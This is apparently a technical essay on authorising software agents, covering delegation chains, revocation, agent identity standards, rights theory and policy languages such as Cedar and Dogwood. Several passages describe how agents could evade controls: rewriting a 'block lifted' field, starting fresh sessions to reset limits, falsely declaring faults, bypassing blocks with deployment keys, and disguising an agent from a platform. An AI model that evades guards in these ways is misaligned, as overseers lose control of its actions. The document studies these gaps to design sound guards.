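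Wu thinks that the Ninth Circuit reached the right result, but that its test, which relies on the route of the data, won't last. Many agents now run on their provider's servers instead of the user's computer, so the route will often point to the provider even when the task is the same. Wu would ask whose task the agent is carrying out. If it is the user's, the provider should presumptively inherit the user's authorisation. The platform can rebut that presumption by identifying a particular access that served the provider's own ends, such as using a customer's login to gather data for another product.

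A platform cannot see the user's instruction, so it may struggle to prove that an agent has gone beyond its errand. Wu answers that the platform can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. That may be enough for a court, but it is too slow for a policy engine that must allow or block a purchase before it goes through. An engineer who adopts the errand test therefore needs each request to include the instruction or a reliable summary of it.

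*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a qualified right for account holders to use an automated proxy. The right has four conditions: the user can revoke it at any time, the agent acts as the user's representative and not as a new account holder, the agent gets no more than the user's existing permissions, and the right covers only how the user exercises those permissions, without adding to them.

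They compare three ways to allocate the final word. Let C mean that the agent meets a certified standard for matters such as explicit authorisation, audit records, request limits and security. In the notation above, the choices are:

| Arrangement | The agent may operate the account if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform control | U ∧ P | The platform can exclude a useful agent after others have invested in it |
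| User control | U | The agent's provider does not bear all the harm the agent may cause |
| Certified delegation | U ∧ (C ∨ P) | Somebody has to set the standard and check agents against it |

Under certified delegation, the platform cannot refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but it can still refuse an uncertified one.

Zhang and Xu argue from an economic model in which the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they know how they will divide the gains, and then bargain. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join.

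A veto can increase a party's share of the value, as an invented example shows. Suppose the user, the provider and the platform produce a value of 12 together, but nothing alone or in a pair that includes the platform. Under platform control, the user and the provider also produce nothing without the platform, so each party gets 4. Under user control, those two can still produce 6 without the platform. The platform then adds 6 when it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible joining orders, and nothing otherwise. It therefore gets 2, leaving 10 for the user and the provider.

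Suppose the user and the provider could make an improvement that costs 2.2 and raises every value in the example by a quarter. The total would rise by 3, so the improvement is worth making. Under platform control, however, their joint share would rise by only 2, from 8 to 10, so they don't make it, a result economists call hold-up. They do make it under user control, because their joint share would rise by 2.5, from 10 to 12.5.

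User control leads the provider to spend too little on safety, because some of the harm from an unsafe agent falls on the platform or on other customers. Zhang and Xu conclude that user control does better where the agent and the user's own work create most of the value, and platform control does better where risks to third parties dominate. Their simulations favour certification as a compromise, but they chose the parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from a real dispute. Certification also requires tracing the certifier's authority.

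The two proposals seem to disagree about concealment. Wu argues that Perplexity did not lose its inherited authorisation by disguising the Assistant, because Amazon's block targeted the customer's choice of software while the customer's login remained valid. The right that Zhang and Xu propose does not protect agents that bypass security systems or override access controls. Zhang and Xu's position is probably safer for a company that writes its own rules, because nobody can trace the authority of an agent that hides what it is.

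IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that when an agent goes where its user was not entitled to send it, the user may be the proper party to pursue instead of the provider, because a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. It reports that Amazon apparently suspended some customers' accounts before reversing course. It also cites *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, in which a court held that a company that directs or induces another party to break the CFAA may be liable for the violation. A specification that records who sent each agent makes this responsibility easier to assign.

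### Delegation one hop at a time

An agent delegates when it passes a task, and some of its authority, to another agent. Suppose R's team is allowed to release fixes to the login and payment services. The team authorises R to release login fixes until Friday. R then asks a deployment agent, D, to release login and payment fixes until Sunday.

D should be able to release login fixes until Friday and nothing more. R could not give D the payment service because R never had it, although the team did. Each hop can narrow the authority it receives but cannot enlarge it. If A₀ is the set of acts that the team may authorise and Gᵢ is the set that hop i purports to grant, the authority at the end of n hops is:

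Aₙ = A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An act belongs to Aₙ only if every grant in the chain includes it. Each set must also include any conditions on its acts. If the team allows R to release only after the tests pass, the same condition applies to D, even if R doesn't mention it. The deployment software should therefore check that the tests have passed rather than rely on R's message to D.

To make that calculation possible, the record of each hop needs to include:

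- who granted the authority and who received it
- the acts and resources it covers
- any conditions and the time it ends
- whether the recipient may delegate further

Drafters easily forget that permission to do something does not include the power to let others do it. A customer who asks an agent to buy shoes has not obviously agreed to let it hand the account to another company's agent.

Intersecting permissions does not work for quantities. If R has a $200 budget and gives two sub-agents $200 each, neither grant exceeds R's limit, but the sub-agents can spend $400 between them. The budget needs a shared counter that every purchase reduces. More generally, checking each action separately can miss a series of permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one.

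An administrator may be able to give engineers access to a database that the administrator may not open. This is consistent with the rule against growth in authority, because the power to grant access differs from permission to use it. The company should record the two separately and limit the power to grant access as it would any other grant.

The power to refuse passes down the chain in the same way. If S hands part of its checking to a scanning agent, the scanner can block only what S could block, and only for the same reasons. The power to lift S's blocks must be granted expressly, because lifting a block expands what R may do. If an owner's policy and an agent's own policy both apply, the specification must also determine which prevails.

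### Revocation has to reach the sub-agents

Suppose the team withdraws R's authority at noon while D is still working on R's instructions. D's authority came through R, so it should end at noon too. An agent has authority only while every grant above it in the chain is still valid.

If the payments team separately authorised D to release login fixes, that grant remains valid. Griffiths and Wade faced this problem in 1976 when they designed permissions for System R, an early IBM database. They decided that revoking a grant should leave the permissions as if that grant had never existed. A user with an independent grant kept access, and one whose access depended on the revoked grant lost it. Software can apply such a rule only if it records who granted what and when, not just who currently has access.

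An agent may still be able to act after someone revokes its permission. Agents often carry a token, a piece of data that a server accepts as proof of permission until it expires. If servers do not check whether anyone has revoked the token, the agent can keep using it until then.

Delegation can lengthen that delay. Suppose each token lasts 60 minutes from issue, and an agent can use its token to get a new one for a sub-agent. R gets a token at noon, and the team revokes R's authority a minute later. R gets a new token for D at 12:59, and D gets another for a third agent at 1:58. The last token expires at 2:58, almost three hours after the revocation. If no token can outlast the one it came from, all three expire at 1:00.

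Checking the whole chain at each use removes the delay, but every action depends on the service that holds the records. If that service fails, a default-deny rule stops all the agents. A reasonable compromise is to check irreversible acts, such as a payment or a release, against the live record and to allow reads with short-lived tokens.

### Standards for agent identity

Existing standards supply some of these pieces. Many websites use OAuth, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) that lets a user authorise one program to act on an account elsewhere without giving it the password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard from 2020, adds a way for a token to name both the user and the program now acting for them, and to list the earlier programs in the chain of delegation.

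However, the standard treats those earlier programs as information only, so a server deciding whether to allow an action must consider the current actor and ignore the previous ones. A rule such as "refuse any release that passed through F" would therefore need something beyond the standard. Under the standard, once a program has exchanged one token for another, cancelling the first also does not automatically cancel the second, though a particular system may add that.

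The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, bases its authorisation rules on OAuth. Its June 2025 version requires a tool server to accept only tokens issued for that server and forbids it to pass a client's token on to another service. These rules stop a tool from reusing an agent's authority elsewhere, but they do not determine whether the user was entitled to authorise the agent. The protocol also makes authorisation optional.

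Work on agents is at an earlier stage. A draft submitted to the IETF in 2025 proposed that a user's consent should name the agent that will act, but anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation and asked for comments. A company that builds a system on these foundations can usually establish which program is calling and for which user. But it has to write its own rules about who may authorise what, and it has to ensure that revoking a permission takes effect for every sub-agent.

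### Check where each entry came from

The company can enforce its own rules with a guard, software that checks each action before it goes through. The designer has to choose whether the guard reads only the current entry or also the record of where it came from.

Provenance is the record of where a permission or restriction came from and what has lawfully changed it. At the release slot, a guard that relies on changeable local state might read a field marked "block lifted" and let R through, even if R itself had changed the field. A provenance guard would look for the act that lifted the block and check that whoever performed it had the power to do so.

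Telling the agents to respect blocks cannot replace such a guard, because a prompt works only if the model follows it. In tests by Xie and colleagues, an instruction to leave existing tasks alone reduced the damage but did not end it. A guard works whether or not the model follows instructions, provided that every action must pass through it and its records are sound.

A guard can also leave work unfinished. POLIS recorded blocked attempts in 51 episodes, of which 44 recovered safely and seven did not. A company that relies on a guard should plan for what an agent does after a refusal.

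The experiment has two main limits. A single planner made the decisions, so POLIS did not test agents that answer to different principals and might dispute each other's authority, as Amazon and Perplexity do. Most of the models were small. A stronger model might commit fewer violations without a guard, but might also be better at getting around one.

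## Check that the entitlements can all hold at once

Two entries can come from people with full authority and still contradict each other. Suppose a company's management promises the repair team that its fix will go live today, and promises the security team that it may keep the service unchanged all day. Both promises come from management, so they pass a provenance check, but management can't keep both. The company can find such contradictions before any agent runs by listing the outcomes each party is entitled to secure and checking whether those entitlements can all hold at once.

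Let r be the outcome in which R releases today, f the outcome in which F releases, and n the outcome in which nothing goes live.

### Entitlements as sets of outcomes

In 1981 the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed writing a right as a pair (G, X), meaning that the group G is legally entitled to have the final outcome fall in the set X, as Peleg and Peters explain in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (2010). A rights-system is the full list of these pairs. A group can have a single member, so S's entitlement to stop every release is (S, {n}). R's entitlement to keep F out of the slot is (R, {r, n}), which excludes f but does not guarantee that R will release.

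An effectivity function, E, arranges the same information by group, with E(G) containing every set of outcomes that group G can guarantee. Wang (2026) gives the standard definition in *Beyond Ability*, where X belongs to E(G) if the members of G can jointly choose actions that put the outcome in X whatever everyone else does. This applies the strict "ensure" reading from Shi's river example to groups.

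Two properties make such guarantees fit together:

- **Monotonicity:** if G can guarantee X, it can also guarantee any larger set that contains X.
- **Superadditivity:** if G can guarantee X, H can guarantee Y, and G and H have no member in common, then G and H together can guarantee X ∩ Y, the outcomes that X and Y share.

Some outcome always occurs, so no group can guarantee the empty set. This gives the consistency condition. If separate groups are entitled to X and Y, then X and Y must share at least one outcome:

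if G ∩ H = ∅, X ∈ E(G) and Y ∈ E(H), then X ∩ Y ≠ ∅

In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, Peleg (1998) asks whether some procedure would let all the parties exercise their rights together, which is a stricter test than checking that the rights don't conflict on paper. He proves that, if everyone acting jointly can bring about any outcome, a procedure with exactly the listed guarantees exists if and only if the effectivity function is monotonic and superadditive.

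### Test the release slot

If R is entitled to {r} and S to {n}, the system is contradictory because the two sets share no outcome. The management has to widen one of the sets, for example by entitling R to {r, n}.

Now suppose R has {r, n}, F has {f, n} and S has {n}. All three sets contain n, so the system passes the test.

Entitlements can conflict even when every two of them share an outcome. Suppose S has no entitlement, but the management is entitled to see something go live every day, which is {r, f}. R's set {r, n} shares n with F's set {f, n}, and the management's set shares r with R's and f with F's, but no outcome belongs to all three. By superadditivity, R and F can together guarantee {n}, which has no outcome in common with {r, f}. For entitlements held by single agents, the drafter should therefore check that every selection of one entitlement from each agent has an outcome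 common to all of them. One agent may hold both {r} and {n} without contradiction, since it exercises only one of them at a time.

Passing the test does not guarantee that anyone acts. With R at {r, n}, F at {f, n} and S at {n}, the following procedure honours every entitlement. S can block everything, which gives n. If S does not block, the outcome depends on whether R and F request the slot:

| | F requests | F holds back |
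|---|---|---|
| **R requests** | n | r |
| **R holds back** | f | n |

R can stop F from releasing by requesting the slot, and F can do the same to R. If both do so, only n remains, even though S has no objection. The earlier requirement that some agent be cleared whenever an eligible, unblocked agent exists does not rule this out. R and F have blocked each other, leaving no unblocked agent to clear.

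The company could change the top left cell from n to r, so that R goes first when both ask. The slot is then always used when an agent asks for it and S is silent, but F loses its entitlement to {f, n}, because a request from F no longer stops R from releasing. If R can guarantee {r, n} and F can guarantee {f, n}, both can do so at once, and the result is n. So a company that wants a release whenever an agent asks and S is silent must remove R's guarantee, F's guarantee or both, and then choose a rule for deciding between them.

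### Groups that share members

Rules that require two parties to agree often create overlapping groups, which the condition for separate groups does not cover. Kretz (2024), in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making*, gives an example with a hiring committee from three departments. Each of the three candidates has two of the three useful qualifications:

| Candidate | Sales experience | Technical expertise | Communication skills | Who votes for the candidate |
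|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Human resources |
| b | Yes | No | Yes | Sales |
| c | No | Yes | Yes | Research |

Each pair of departments can jointly insist on one qualification: human resources and sales on sales experience, human resources and research on technical expertise, and sales and research on communication skills. With the votes in the table, each pair agrees on its qualification, so the committee must appoint somebody with all three, but no such candidate exists.

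Kretz's test starts from every minimal impossible combination, a set of properties that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped. The rights are consistent exactly when, for each such combination, the groups with rights to its properties have at least one member in common. That member votes for a real candidate, who lacks at least one of the properties, so the groups can never insist on all of them at once. In the example, no department belongs to all three groups. The contradiction goes away if the right to insist on one of the qualifications belongs only to the whole committee.

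An engineer needs this version of the test wherever one agent's vote can count towards several joint approvals.

### Sen's paradox

So far an entitlement has been a power to secure an outcome. The company might instead appoint a coordinator that collects each agent's preferences and computes one overall ranking. An entitlement would then give an agent the last word on part of that ranking. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that this approach runs into trouble with only two people. Sen imposed three conditions:

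- The method must work for any preferences people may have.
- If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the overall ranking must agree (the Pareto condition).
- At least two people must each be decisive over some pair of outcomes, so that the overall ranking of that pair follows their own preference.

His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Lewd and Prude. Lewd would like to read the book but would rather Prude had to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.

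| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Each person has the right to decide how reading the book themselves ranks against nobody reading it. Lewd's right puts "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude's right puts "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto condition puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads". These rankings form a cycle, so every outcome has another ranked above it.

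The proof extends to any two pairs. If both people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it. If their pairs share one outcome, the book example applies. If the pairs share no outcome, let one person be decisive over a and b and the other over c and d. Suppose the first ranks the outcomes d, a, b, c from best to worst, and the second ranks them b, c, d, a. The first person's right puts a above b, and the second's puts c above d. Both prefer b to c and d to a, so the ranking forms a cycle, with a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a.

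Kretz treats the Pareto condition as one more right, which Lewd and Prude hold jointly. The three groups with rights are then Lewd alone, Prude alone and the two together. No one belongs to all three, so his test detects the paradox.

Only one person can have the book, just as only one agent can have the release slot. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) notes that the two people's choices are therefore not independent. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, go further and call the book case a classical allocation problem, in which a planner must assign a single item. The same circle arises with the release slot if R ranks the outcomes f > r > n, F ranks them n > f > r, and each is decisive over its own release.

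Weaker rights leave more room to escape the paradox. For example, *Rights and Consent* (Ju, 2004) defines rights whose exercise depends on the consent of others. A release that needs S's approval has a similar structure.

### Gibbard's shirts

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that rights over a ranking can contradict each other even without the Pareto condition. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. Person 1 wants the shirts to match and person 2 wants them to differ. In the table, "wb" means that person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue.

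| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | ww | bb | wb | bw |
| Person 2 | wb | bw | ww | bb |

Let each person be decisive over any two outcomes that differ only in that person's own shirt. Then:

- person 1 puts ww above bw
- person 2 puts bw above bb
- person 1 puts bb above wb
- person 2 puts wb above ww

This is again a circle, and it uses nothing but the two people's rights over their own clothes.

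Most people would see no contradiction in letting two people dress themselves, and the effectivity function produces none. Person 1 can guarantee {ww, wb} by wearing white or {bw, bb} by wearing blue. Person 2 can guarantee {ww, bw} by wearing white or {wb, bb} by wearing blue. Each of person 1's sets shares exactly one outcome with each of person 2's. Kretz reaches the same result for neighbours who paint their own houses. The rights are consistent if they give each neighbour control over the colour of their own walls, but not if they give each control over a ranking.

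### Rights as available moves

The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection to Sen in 1974, and the economist Robert Sugden developed it in 1985. They held that a right lets its holder choose an action within a procedure but gives no control over a social ranking. *Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) sets out the idea as a game form, which lists the parties, the actions open to each and the outcome of every combination of actions. A game form is a game without the parties' preferences. The table of requests for the release slot is part of a game form, and S's option to block completes it.

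Gaertner and colleagues also gave a counterexample to Sen's definition. Pattanaik and Xu retell it with the preferences in the shirt table. Neither person knows what the other wants, so each picks the shirt whose worst result is least bad. For person 1, the worst result of wearing white is wb, the third choice, and the worst result of wearing blue is bw, the fourth. For person 2, the worst result of wearing white is ww, the third choice, and the worst result of wearing blue is bb, the fourth. Both therefore wear white. Person 2 prefers wb to ww, so the result violates person 2's right as Sen defines it, even though nobody stopped person 2 from wearing blue.

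If both people instead aim for their best possible result, person 1 still wears white but person 2 wears blue. The outcome changes even though the preferences and available shirts are the same, so a rule that computes the outcome from preferences alone cannot describe what happens when people choose freely. Pattanaik and Xu find that Sen's definition works better when it covers only a choice between two available outcomes, for example when person 1 has no blue shirt and person 2 knows it.

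Sen replied in 1992 that somebody has to decide which actions a game form admits. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, quote his warning that "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'." Their example is a smoker and a non-smoker in a public space. A game form can represent a right to smoke or a right to clean air equally well, but it gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, people have to compare the outcomes, which brings back the considerations in Sen's approach.

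Sen seems right about this. To decide whether S should have a block, the company has to ask how much harm a bad release would do and how much a delayed repair would do. It cannot decide this by studying game forms.

### Conflicts that remain

Game forms remove the contradiction between rights, but exercising consistent rights can still lead to bad results. Peleg proves that when one person wants their shirts to match and the other wants them to differ, no procedure that gives them exactly these rights over their shirts has an equilibrium without random choices. Whatever the outcome, one of them would gain by changing shirts. He suggests allowing random choices or amending the rights. Two software agents that could keep revising their choices might cycle through the four outcomes indefinitely, so the procedure needs a point after which choices are final.

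The agents can also still end up with an inefficient outcome. Peleg derives a weak liberal paradox for game forms, which states that if two parties can each veto the same outcome, some preferences produce an equilibrium that everyone likes less than another available outcome. Suppose R, F and S all prefer r to n. R doesn't request the slot because it expects a block, and S keeps a standing block in place because it expects no request worth checking. F holds back too. No agent can improve the outcome by changing only its own action, so the fix stays unreleased although all three want it live.

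The order of moves also affects what each person can guarantee. If both people pick their shirts at the same time, neither can guarantee a match. If person 2 sees person 1's shirt first, person 2 can guarantee a match, {ww, bb}, by copying it, or a mismatch by picking the other colour. Peleg concludes that the sequential procedure does not represent the original rights. Similarly, letting one agent read another's pending request may give the first agent an unintended power.

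### What effectivity functions leave out

An effectivity function shows what each group can secure, but not how. In *Rights as alternative game forms*, Deb (2004) distinguishes protocol, autonomy and power as three dimensions of rights. He shows that the effectivity function captures everything relevant to rights only under a particular condition.

McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, illustrate the loss with a mine owner and a worker. Under one set of rules, an employment contract must state whether the worker attends church, and after signing, the two can change that clause only together. Under another set, the worker always decides about church alone. Both sets give the same effectivity function, although only the first lets the worker sign away a freedom. Under either set, the worker can stay unemployed and attend church or not, the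 owner can refuse to hire, and the two together can bring about employment with or without church attendance.

S's approval raises the same problem. The rules could make it final, or they could let S withdraw it until the release goes live. Leaving F aside, the effectivity functions are identical in both cases: S and R can each guarantee n alone, and together they can guarantee r. But if a flaw is found after S approves and before the release goes live, S can block the release only under the second rule. The specification therefore has to state whether an agent can still block an action after agreeing to it.

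Game forms also leave out motives. Pattanaik and Xu point out that freedom of religion forbids an employer to dismiss a worker only when the reason is the worker's religion. A company may want S to block releases because of security flaws but not to favour S's own team. A guard cannot observe S's motive, so the rules should require something the guard can check, such as a reproducible report of the flaw.

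### The model to use for software agents

A specification for software agents should be a game form, and the drafter should use the effectivity function to check it. A ranking of outcomes is a poor basis for the specification because deployment software can detect that R has requested the slot or that S has sent a block, but not what R or S prefers. A language-model agent may not even have stable preferences. A new model version could also make it more cautious or more daring, so that its choices change while its preferences stay the same, as happened with the people in the shirt example. The rules about who may release should not change with the model version.

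McQuillin and Sugden object that game forms contain too much detail, because many different bargaining procedures respect the same right to make contracts. This is a good objection for a philosopher who wants to describe the right in general, but it matters less to an engineer, who has to build one particular procedure and so must specify the order of moves, the information each agent sees and the result of every combination of moves. Silence should count as a move, with its own entry in the table of results, so that the outcome is still defined if an agent crashes.

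From a finished game form, the drafter can work out each agent's power over each outcome by asking whether the agent can guarantee it and whether the agent can prevent it. Wang uses these two questions to distinguish four kinds of power, and warns that an agent which can only prevent an outcome may still have leverage. If S may block and R goes first when both agents request the slot, the answers are:

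| | r (R releases) | f (F releases) | n (nothing goes live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Can prevent | Can prevent | Neither |
| F | Neither | Can prevent | Neither |
| S | Can prevent | Can prevent | Can guarantee |

Under the earlier procedure, competing requests cancelled each other, so F could also prevent r. F could not release the fix or put its own function live unless S allowed it, but it could have held up a repair to bargain for something else.

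The result of the calculation depends on which moves are listed. McQuillin and Sugden note that this approach assumes everyone follows the rules and assigns no consequences to illegitimate actions. For software agents, the drafter should run the check again with every move the agents are technically able to make. If F holds a deployment key that works despite a block, F can guarantee f, and S can no longer guarantee n.

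## Choose the rule for when a permission meets a prohibition

Suppose the company has two standing rules, each written by a team authorized to write it. The repair team's rule permits R to release fixes for live faults. The security team's rule forbids every agent to release during a freeze, when the service should stay unchanged. A fault appears during a freeze, and R asks to release its fix. Both rules match the request, so the guard needs a conflict rule, which decides the outcome when one rule permits an action and another forbids it. S does not have to raise a block, because the prohibition applies whether or not S is watching.

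### Five answers to one request

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language published by the standards body OASIS, lets drafters choose a conflict rule for each policy or write their own. The table applies four of XACML's standard rules to R's request, along with explicit priority, under which a drafter ranks particular rules against each other.

| Conflict rule | How it decides | R's Saturday fix | Main cost |
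|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | One matching prohibition is enough to refuse | Deny | A prohibition that is too broad stops urgent work until someone rewrites it |
| Permit overrides | One matching permission is enough to allow | Permit | A careless permission cancels every prohibition it overlaps |
| First applicable | The first matching rule in the list decides | Permit if the repair rule comes first, deny if the freeze does | Moving a line can change the answer |
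| Only one applicable | There is an answer only if exactly one policy applies | Indeterminate | Overlapping policies produce no decision |
| Explicit priority | The higher-ranked rule decides | Permit if the repair rule outranks the freeze, otherwise deny | Somebody has to rank every pair that can collide |

"Only one applicable" compares whole policies, so the table assumes that each team keeps its rule in its own policy. It checks only whether each policy covers the request, so it would return "Indeterminate" even if both teams' policies permitted the fix. That result could serve as an alarm where two teams' responsibilities should never overlap, but at the release slot they overlap all the time. OASIS removed "Only one applicable" from its 2024 draft of XACML 4.0. The other three rules remain in OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that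 restates XACML's model without tying it to one file format.

Permit overrides makes sense where a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong permission, for example when an agent needs to read logs during an outage. At the release slot, permit overrides would let any team that can grant permissions cancel the freeze. First applicable works well for a short list that one person maintains, but once several teams insert rules, each team has to know which rules come before its own.

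Some systems combine these rules. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs an agent and checks its tool calls. The software first refuses any call blocked by a built-in safety check, the limits of read-only mode or a denial set for the current run. For other calls, the first matching rule from the host application decides or, if none matches, the first matching rule of the current permission mode. The order of these later rules therefore matters, but none of them can override an earlier refusal. If no rule matches, the software asks the user about tools marked as needing confirmation and allows the rest. An operator who wants default deny has to add a final rule that refuses everything.

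### Cedar: a prohibition always wins

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, uses deny overrides for AI agents. Its AgentCore platform places a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway checks each tool call against policies outside the agent's code. This feature has been generally available since March 2026. The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language in which every policy either permits or forbids.

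Let p be true if at least one permit policy matches the request, and d be true if at least one forbid policy does. As Cedar's documentation sets out, the request goes through only if:

p ∧ ¬d

Cedar refuses a request if no policy matches it, which gives default deny. It also refuses if both a permission and a prohibition match. The order of the policies does not affect the decision, and AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports a proof of this by automated reasoning.

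The company's two rules could look like this, with shorter names than AgentCore would use:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"R",
  action == Action::"release",
  resource == Slot::"main"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release",
  resource == Slot::"main"
)
when { context.freeze };
```

During a freeze, the second policy matches R's request, so Cedar refuses it. Suppose the repair team then adds another permit policy for live faults. That policy can make p true, but p was true already, and d has not changed. No permission that anyone adds later can restore the action. The exception has to go into the prohibition itself:

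```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release",
  resource == Slot::"main"
)
when { context.freeze }
unless { principal == Agent::"R" && context.liveFault };
```

R can now release its fix on Saturday, while F still has to wait. The "unless" clause only exempts R from the prohibition, so R still needs the original permit policy. The monitoring system should set `liveFault`, because otherwise R could declare a fault whenever it wanted the slot.

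The best reason to use this rule is that the security team can read its prohibition alone and know that nobody else's permission will weaken it. For this reason, AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbid policies for emergency shutdowns and legal requirements. The drawback is that the repair team has to ask the security team to edit the prohibition each time it needs an exception, which delays R's fix if the security team is slow. A prohibition with many exceptions also becomes hard to read.

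Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, which a drafter could easily miss. If the guard sends a request without the `freeze` field, the prohibition produces an error, Cedar ignores it, and the permit policy lets R release during a freeze. Cedar's designers chose this because, in an application with 100 working policies, an error in the 101st could otherwise make Cedar refuse every request. Cedar lists the failed policies with its answer, so for something as hard to undo as a release, the guard should read that list and refuse if a prohibition is on it.

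### Dogwood: conditions on what happened earlier

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a Cedar policy cannot by itself depend on whether S approved a fix earlier or how much an agent has already spent. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), AWS released the Dogwood language in August to add such conditions. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and prohibitions still override permissions in Dogwood.

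AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an agent that may sell shares only if somebody approved a sale of the same stock and number of shares within the past hour. An equivalent rule for the release slot would let R release a fix only if S had approved that fix within the past hour. AgentCore checks the condition against a log that records requests, successful responses and errors as separate events.

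When a rule depends on an agent's earlier actions, the drafter has to choose carefully between counting requests and counting responses. InfoQ retells AWS's example of an agent with a $5,000 limit that sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. A policy that adds up responses allows all three, because there are no responses yet, and the agent spends $6,000. A policy that adds up requests refuses the third. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes an approval that is good for one transfer and counts as used once a transfer has completed. That example appears to have the same gap, since two transfers sent together would both be allowed before either had completed.

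The log also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so an agent that has reached its limit can start a new session with an empty history. This is a serious weakness for the release slot, because R and F would probably run in separate sessions. AWS's guide shows how to make two actions exclude each other, but under such a rule, a release that R requested in one session could not block F in another. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add policies for locks and handoffs between agents. AgentCore's count of past events also cannot establish that two approvals came from different agents, so it cannot enforce a rule that S and a second reviewer must both agree.

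Temporal policies have other drawbacks. AgentCore allows at most 25 of them per engine and looks back no more than 24 hours. If an administrator adds or changes one, AgentCore ends the open sessions, and any approvals recorded in them are lost. Cedar's automated policy analysis tools do not work on temporal conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A drafter can still analyse the plain Cedar prohibitions on their own. Anything they refuse will still be refused after the drafter adds temporal policies, because no added policy can cancel a prohibition.

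### AgenticRei: rules that rank other rules

Joshi and colleagues built explicit priority into AgenticRei, the prototype introduced earlier for its default-deny verdicts. It uses Rei, a policy language based on deontic logic. Their example concerns the export of data and has three entries:

- No agent may export a regulated dataset.
- An agent may export one if it presents a credential from the company's compliance authority, which the policy identifies by name.
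- The permission outranks the prohibition.

An agent with the right credential can export the dataset. AgenticRei refuses an agent that has no credential or has one from a different issuer.

A Cedar drafter could get the same decisions as this policy by adding "unless the compliance authority issued the credential" to the prohibition and writing a matching permit policy. Joshi and colleagues' claim that engines such as Cedar cannot express the policy is therefore too strong if it refers to the decisions. However, Cedar lacks a separate entry for the ranking. With that entry, a higher authority can make an exception without editing the prohibition, and an auditor can see which rule prevailed and why.

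The ranking then needs a record of who set it, because if F can write rankings, it can put its own permission above the freeze. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a protocol that lets a subordinate authority extend its parent's rules but not override them.

AgenticRei also attaches duties to permissions. In a payments example, an agent may not make a high-value payment by itself, but a permission that requires treasury approval outranks that prohibition. The permission carries a duty to file a report with the US financial-crime authority within 15 days. If the recipient is legally exempt from such reports, a dispensation outranks the duty. XACML can also attach obligations to a decision, and the enforcing software must refuse access if it cannot carry them out. AgenticRei cannot make the agent file the report, but it goes further than XACML by recording the duty before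 the agent receives the result of its action, then tracking the deadline and alerting somebody if the agent misses it.

In preliminary measurements on one machine, AgenticRei took under 10 milliseconds per decision, including any lookup of duties. The query itself took less than one millisecond, and most of the rest was spent sending it over a local web connection. AWS reports that Cedar typically takes under one millisecond, even with hundreds of policies. The set-ups differ, and both delays are small compared with the seconds an agent's language model may need to choose an action, so speed is a poor reason to prefer either.

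The maturity of the two systems matters more. AgenticRei only simulates credential checks. It compares the issuer's name with a list of trusted issuers but does not verify a cryptographic signature, so the export example does not show that a forged credential would be rejected. Work to connect the prototype to production agent systems is ongoing, and Rei has no tool for finding conflicts before the rules take effect.

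Deny overrides is probably the better default at the release slot, where several teams write rules and a bad release usually does more harm than a late one. Ranking is worth its extra complexity where one authority must be able to override a rule it may not edit, or where a permission comes with duties. A specification should state its conflict rule even if it names its policy language, because the language doesn't always determine the rule. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated*, for example, describes a service that reads Cedar conditions but uses a configured priority to choose between a permission and a prohibition.

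### Higher, later or more specific

Ranking rules by hand takes a lot of work, since 20 permissions and 30 prohibitions could conflict in up to 600 pairs. Lawyers have long used three general maxims instead: the rule from the higher authority prevails (*lex superior*), the later rule prevails (*lex posterior*), and the more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*).

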